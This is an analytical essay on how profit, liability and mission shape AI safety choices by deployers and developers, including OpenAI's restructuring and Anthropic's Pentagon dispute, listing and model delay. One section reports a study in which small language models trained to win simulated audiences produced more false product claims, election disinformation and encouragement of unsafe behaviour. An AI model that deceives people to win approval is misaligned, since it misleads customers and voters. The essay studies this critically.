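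Now a law requires the deployer's product to reach 49 points. If the developer does nothing, the deployer spends $24.01 to add all 49 points and receives $24.50, for a profit of 49 cents. The developer also earns $24.50 without spending anything, so it stops investing, and safety falls from 50 points to 49.

A stronger rule for both companies has the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 50 points and the deployer 100, each adds 50 and earns $50 − $25 = $25. Both companies are better off than without regulation, but they could not have achieved this with an informal promise, because once the developer had added its 50 points, the deployer could earn $31.25 by adding only 25.

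The two models differ partly in when the companies bargain. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer agrees on its share before investing, so it keeps half the revenue even if it does none of the work. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate fees after the developer has invested, so a developer that does less cannot charge as much. A weak rule for deployers is therefore more likely to backfire where long contracts fix the developer's share in advance.

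### Training models to win customers

If a deployer doesn't pay for the harm its product causes, it may profit from a less honest product. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when language models learn to win over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

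For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different backgrounds who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version, and in one variant also on the audience's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the results for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for the variant with comments:

| Task and model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | False content before | After |
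|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. The campaign statements also contained more populist language, and the posts encouraged unsafe behaviour more, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

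The percentage increases sound larger than the changes themselves. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40%, but from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to 13. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, although the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. (Llama's own disinformation rose by 26%.)

False claims also can't explain most of Llama's gain in sales, because the checks flagged only 2.6% of its pitches after training. A deployer that screened out the false pitches could probably keep most of the extra sales. It would have a reason to if it expected fines or returned goods, but the training included no such penalties.

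The simulated audience predicted real preferences well in the one case where El and Zou checked. People preferred the trained Llama's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, close to the simulated result. But El and Zou acknowledge that a real customer can discover that a case isn't silicone and stop buying from the seller. The results also depend on how the researchers describe the audience. When they based personas only on traits such as age and income, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but on average election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

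Developers can limit what deployers do with their models. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election content, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

### Deployers with other aims

Many deployers are not businesses. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that, in a 2024 survey of 2,174 US hospitals, 41% of nonprofit hospitals used generative AI in their record systems, compared with 17% of government hospitals and 6.5% of for-profit ones. For-profit hospitals might be expected to adopt AI first if only the hope of profit drove adoption. However, another 51% of for-profit hospitals planned to start within a year, so many of them were interested but slower to adopt.

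Among hospitals with Epic's record system, 49% used generative AI, compared with 16% of those with Oracle's. A hospital's existing software may therefore influence its decision to use generative AI as much as its aims do.

Using another 2024 survey, Friebel, Arnold and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* that 33% of hospitals owned by private equity had fully integrated AI in at least one area, compared with 32% of nonprofit and government hospitals and 9% of other for-profit hospitals. These estimates adjust for size and other differences. As with nursing homes, a model that treats all for-profit owners alike would miss the difference between private equity and other for-profit owners.

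Friebel and colleagues suggest that access to capital may explain the pattern, since hospital AI often costs $2.5–5 million upfront and takes 18 to 24 months to pay off. If so, the hospitals face different constraints but may still have similar objectives. The evidence is thin, because only 105 of the other for-profit hospitals answered the AI questions, and just nine of them had adopted AI. When the comparison leaves out hospitals that private equity firms used to own, the gap shrinks to nine points and is no longer statistically significant.

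Some organisations adopt AI for their own staff before they know whether it pays. One example is *AI scribes*, which listen to medical appointments and write the notes. PHTI's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), a report by a health technology institute, found that early users thought scribes probably reduced burnout, while the financial effect was unclear. Axios' *Early evidence shows AI scribes reduce burnout, but without financial improvement* (2025) reported that the promise of less stress for clinicians was driving adoption. A profit-seeking hospital might also buy scribes to reduce clinicians' stress, because replacing doctors who quit is expensive.

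Other internal uses affect revenue more directly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that scheduling and billing were among the fastest-growing uses of predictive AI. Nonprofit hospitals need revenue too, so using even a billing tool is little evidence of whether a hospital puts profit first. A company that uses AI internally is also harmed by many of the errors itself, such as a badly planned shift, so it has a reason to prevent them even without a liability law.

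Public agencies have no profit to maximise, yet they are adopting AI quickly. The US congressional watchdog GAO found that reported AI uses at 11 federal agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that generative AI uses increased ninefold. The agencies wanted to improve internal operations and public services, and complying with federal policy was one of their main difficulties. A model of their choices would therefore need to include rules and budgets.

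Even so, the developers that supply these agencies may respond to profit in the usual way. In the liability example, an agency or hospital that would pay 2 more for safety because it cares about the public has the same effect as a law that adds 2 of liability, since either one leads the developer to do the training. Suppliers' motives can also influence what agencies buy. GAO (2026) found that some agencies sought out AI products, while in other cases companies approached the agencies.

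## What AI developers have done when money and mission conflicted

Developers also claim aims beyond profit. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. These companies have far more at stake than volunteers in a paid race, so their choices should be better evidence of what developers want, although most of those choices could be explained by more than one motive.

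### Which choices are informative

A choice is evidence of a company's motives only if the most profitable option differs from the one that best serves its mission. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model now instead of testing it for three more months. Testing could still be more profitable if a reputation for care brought in $200 million from cautious customers, saved $150 million in pay because researchers like working there, and headed off a law that would cost the company $200 million. Waiting would then be worth $550 million, so a company that wanted only profit would wait.

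If those benefits are worth only $300 million, waiting costs the company $200 million. Unless the company miscalculated, some other aim probably explains the choice. But that aim may not be the mission, because leaders who want power or prestige might pay the same amount to become the people governments consult about AI.

An observer also needs to know what the company expected when it decided, and whether the law left it a choice.

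### OpenAI's need for capital

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) quotes its founding promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The promise helped OpenAI hire leading researchers.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, saying it needed investment and talent. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could return no more than $1 billion. One critic thought the cap was so high that it might as well not exist.

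In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently in part because they thought he was neglecting safety. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), 700 of the 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor. Within days the board reinstated Altman, and all but one of the other directors left. The employees may have wanted to protect the value of their shares, or may have trusted Altman more than the board.

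Investors then pressed for a more conventional company. According to Feldman and colleagues, the money raised in a 2024 funding round that valued OpenAI at $157 billion would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business within two years. SoftBank made new funding conditional on removing the cap, which suggests the cap did matter to later investors. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove it and to make the nonprofit an ordinary shareholder without control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose approval OpenAI needed, insisted that the nonprofit stay in charge.

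The final version of OpenAI's restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The company's business became a public benefit corporation with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% and appoints every director. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only the mission, and a committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. Fortune (2025) reports that the deal also lifted restrictions on raising capital and gave Microsoft a 27% stake worth about $135 billion.

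A company that wanted only profit would have sought this money, and so would one that hoped to make AGI safe and believed it had to build AGI first. The arrangement would also suit leaders who wanted power, because it brings in capital while giving investors little control. Outside shareholders can remove at most a third of the directors in a year, whereas the Foundation can replace directors immediately.

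In its December 2024 plan, OpenAI was willing to end the nonprofit's control to get funding. The nonprofit kept control largely because officials required it, so the final structure is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wanted. The December plan is better evidence because OpenAI made it before the attorneys general had ruled anything out.

The Foundation's stake also makes it harder to separate the mission from money. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), valued the stake at about $130 billion. If a cautious decision reduced the company's value by $10 billion, the Foundation would have $2.6 billion less to give away. Even directors who cared only about doing good would have to weigh that loss against the benefit of caution.

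Elon Musk, a former OpenAI board member, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose for profit. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the amount at stake at $150 billion. The verdict is poor evidence of OpenAI's motives, because a company can win a lawsuit whatever its motives. Musk's motives are also unclear, because he owns a rival developer, xAI, that would gain if OpenAI lost.

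### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then announced a federal ban on the company's technology in February 2026, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

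Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation. By late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

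These costs don't show how much Anthropic expected to lose when it refused. Suppose it expected to lose $300 million in contracts and saw a 10% chance of a wider ban that would cost $4 billion. The expected cost of refusing would have been $700 million. If refusing was expected to bring $800 million worth of customer trust and easier hiring, a profit-seeking company would also have refused, and then lost more than it expected.

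Anthropic's persistence after the ban is more informative, because by then it could see much of the cost. But giving in would have damaged the reputation its refusal had earned, so a company seeking only profit could still have held out. A wish for power also fits, since Anthropic was claiming a right to decide how a government may use AI. The dispute is better evidence of a motive besides profit than anything in OpenAI's restructuring, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much profit, if any, it knowingly gave up.

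OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction in 2024, when it removed a ban on military use from its usage policy. Feldman and colleagues point out that this may have made defence contracts possible.

Anthropic also retreated from one of its own promises in the same month as the federal ban. Its earlier safety policy committed it to stop development under certain conditions, whatever its rivals did. Under the new policy, it has to stop only if it is ahead of its rivals and the risk of catastrophe is material. The change would suit a company that wanted profit, because stopping costs less money when no rival is ahead. But a company devoted to safety might also make it, because stopping while behind leaves the most advanced work to others. Someone who saw only the policy change could form the opposite impression of the company from someone who saw only the Pentagon dispute.

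### Google and Meta

OpenAI and Anthropic dominate this record partly because they wrote their missions into legal documents that outsiders can judge them against. Google featured the motto "Don't Be Evil" when it went public in 2004, but Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes that the motto was not legally binding.

In 2020, Google AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell worked on a paper about the harms of language models like those Google was building. Feldman and colleagues report that a manager told Google's researchers to retract the paper or take their names off it. Gebru said she would resign at a later date unless Google explained the decision. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, which she described as a firing. About two months later, Google fired Mitchell, citing violations of its code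 of conduct and security rules.

Google had paid for the research, so it was willing to spend some money on ethics. Profit could explain both why it hired the researchers, whose work was good for its image, and why it objected once they criticised an important technology. But the dispute could also have been about managers' authority, and the official reasons for firing Mitchell may have been genuine. Google's choice shows that spending on safety or ethics staff is weak evidence of a mission, because that spending doesn't show how a company will respond when acting on their findings would cost it money.

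Meta gave up revenue by letting people download its Llama models for free. Either a belief in openness or a profit motive could explain this, because Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and free models take sales from rivals that charge for access.

### Directors who can overrule investors

Fried and Reiter argue against giving power over a company to *mission guardians*, people whom investors did not appoint and who can put the mission ahead of profit. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

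When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their conflicts privately for about two decades. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. The decision led to boycotts and lawsuits, prompted several US states to sell Unilever securities, and cost Unilever's investors billions of dollars in market value. It also brought about the sales the board wanted to stop, because in 2022 Unilever responded by giving the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

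Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's firing. The directors nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors, Altman stayed, and several researchers with a reputation for caution eventually left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may do too much as easily as too little, because nobody can write a contract that rewards them for "benefiting humanity".

The more common criticism is that guardians do too little. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats Altman's return as a sign that OpenAI may have drifted from its mission, because a powerful investor and an irreplaceable workforce overturned the nonprofit's decision. On this view, the directors failed because they had too little power.

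Defenders of guardians can also point out that three companies are a very small sample, and that one of these arrangements worked quietly for twenty years. Guardians may do most of their good by discouraging managers from proposing reckless plans, which outsiders never hear about. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians inside AI companies could benefit society, because governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-moving technology. But they doubt guardians at one or two companies would achieve much, since rivals would take the business those companies refused.

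Anthropic's guardians are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who choose a majority of the company's directors. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and think it will keep the trustees from going too far.

A switch like this limits how much profit the company can give up. Suppose shareholders will remove the trustees over any decision that costs more than $3 billion. The trustees can then approve a safety delay that costs $2 billion and prevents $10 billion of public harm, but not one that costs $5 billion and prevents $50 billion. So the company makes its largest choices for profit, as in the earlier example of the firm that would give up at most $5 million to stay in its founder's town. Fried and Reiter reply that shareholders probably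 wouldn't use the switch if humanity were really in danger. But shareholders would have to believe the warning, which they have a financial reason to doubt.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion. The listing was a change of regime because it changed who owns the company and who can vote.

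Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, defines the company's public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. Like those of any public benefit corporation, its directors must balance this aim against shareholders' returns and other interests. The filing separates votes from profits by creating five kinds of share:

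| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public and other investors | one per share | yes |
| N | mainly business partners | almost none | yes |
| F | the seven founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of the general vote | none |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects and removes a majority of directors | none |
| E | employees other than the founders | limited matters only | none |

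Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust would take charge only once enough founders had left.

The founders' votes also far exceed their financial stake. According to Fried and Reiter, each founder appeared to own slightly less than 2% of the company in February 2026, or less than 14% among all seven. If the founders chose to give up $10 billion of the company's value, other owners would bear more than $8.6 billion of the loss. The founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, so their own loss would be less than $280 million after donations.

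This makes it cheap for the founders to pursue other aims, as it is for the manager who owns 20% of a firm and wants a luxurious office. Those aims could be safety, but also fame or influence. Founders who plan to give away a fortune may still want a larger one so that they can give more.

Investors without votes can still put pressure on the company. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed about $800 billion to computing power and had $131 billion on hand before the listing. Even with the $81.3 billion it raised, most of the $800 billion has to come from sales or new funding. Employees also have a personal stake in the share price. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Someone with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a cautious announcement cut the price by 10%. Employees'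 votes may also matter if the founders ever want to overrule the Trust.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to pay less for its shares. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, although US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The rise shows strong demand at the offer price, but not whether investors would have paid more for an ordinary company with the same business.

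Anthropic also warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is consistent with its mission, but companies also list risks in investor filings to protect themselves from lawsuits. According to experts cited by the Associated Press, Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told the AP that the real test will come if providing that benefit becomes costly.

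### Pacing and a delayed model

Anthropic has often called for the option to slow AI development while raising money to speed it up. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that in June 2026 the company filed a confidential draft for its listing three days before its research institute urged the world to preserve an option to slow or pause. Doing both is not necessarily hypocritical, but it doesn't prove that the company is following a mission, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model even firms that want only profit may prefer a joint slowdown and still race if their rivals do.

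According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in the October filing that it would not slow its AI development alone. It said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would take the other measures only if they applied across the industry.

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

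Amodei also proposed laws for all leading developers. The laws would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would increase sales by a tenth, delaying it by six weeks would cost nearly $800 million in revenue. Anthropic may recover some of that through fewer accidents and more trust, and the announcement may also help win support for laws that bind its rivals.

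The effect on safety may be small as well. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or at most half a day for each week of delay, perhaps because smaller-scale research continues. The estimate does not cover how much Anthropic's security and alignment will improve in those six weeks, which was the delay's stated purpose. But it makes the delay weak evidence that the company would slow down enough to postpone dangerous AI by much.

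David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that large companies support rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. If required tests cost $100 million, they would take less than 0.2% of a year's revenue from a company that earns $60 billion, but 20% from one that earns $500 million. Amodei's plan covers only frontier labs, though, and few small companies train frontier models. The wait would also most hurt the developer with the strongest model, so whether Anthropic would gain from it depends on how its models compare with its competitors'.

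Amodei could support the law out of self-interest or concern for safety, so his support doesn't show which matters more. A sacrifice that Anthropic made alone, without asking anything of its rivals, would be better evidence. The six-week delay comes closest, but it is a small sacrifice for a company of Anthropic's size.

### What researchers say about the pressure to release

Researchers describe financial reasons both to release powerful models and to withhold them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, including seven who worked at leading AI companies and four who had left them. The interviewers asked whether developers would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected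 companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release.

In ten interviews, researchers mentioned financial pressure to release models. The founder of a startup said that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. But in twelve interviews, researchers said that companies would withhold a model to avoid helping competitors, and in ten they said that companies would save scarce computing power for their own research. A researcher who had left a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing power might produce as much research as $1 million in salaries.

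A company that wants only profit might release a model or withhold it, depending on whether customers or its own researchers can make more money with it. In six interviews, security came up as a reason to withhold a model. When a developer says it is withholding a model for safety, outsiders can't easily tell whether the reason is actually commercial.

The interviews are limited evidence of what companies will do. The team invited 182 people, and most did not take part. Those who did were mostly predicting decisions that other people would make, and they spoke before the listing and the Pentagon dispute.

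Some of them also said that people who believe strongly in AI's importance tend to join the leading companies, and one said that their leaders talk openly about the dangers. This may be entirely sincere, but someone who thinks the world is safer if their employer leads will see each commercial success as progress for the mission, and may never have to choose between money and mission. Fried and Reiter write that people's real motives are "often hidden, sometimes even from themselves".

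Anthropic's pause on general releases will be a partial test of its motives. If its filters improve and it still keeps its best models for its own research, the commercial reasons the researchers gave would become more plausible. If it releases the models promptly, that will reveal little about its motives, because releasing them would by then both be profitable and follow from its stated safety policy.
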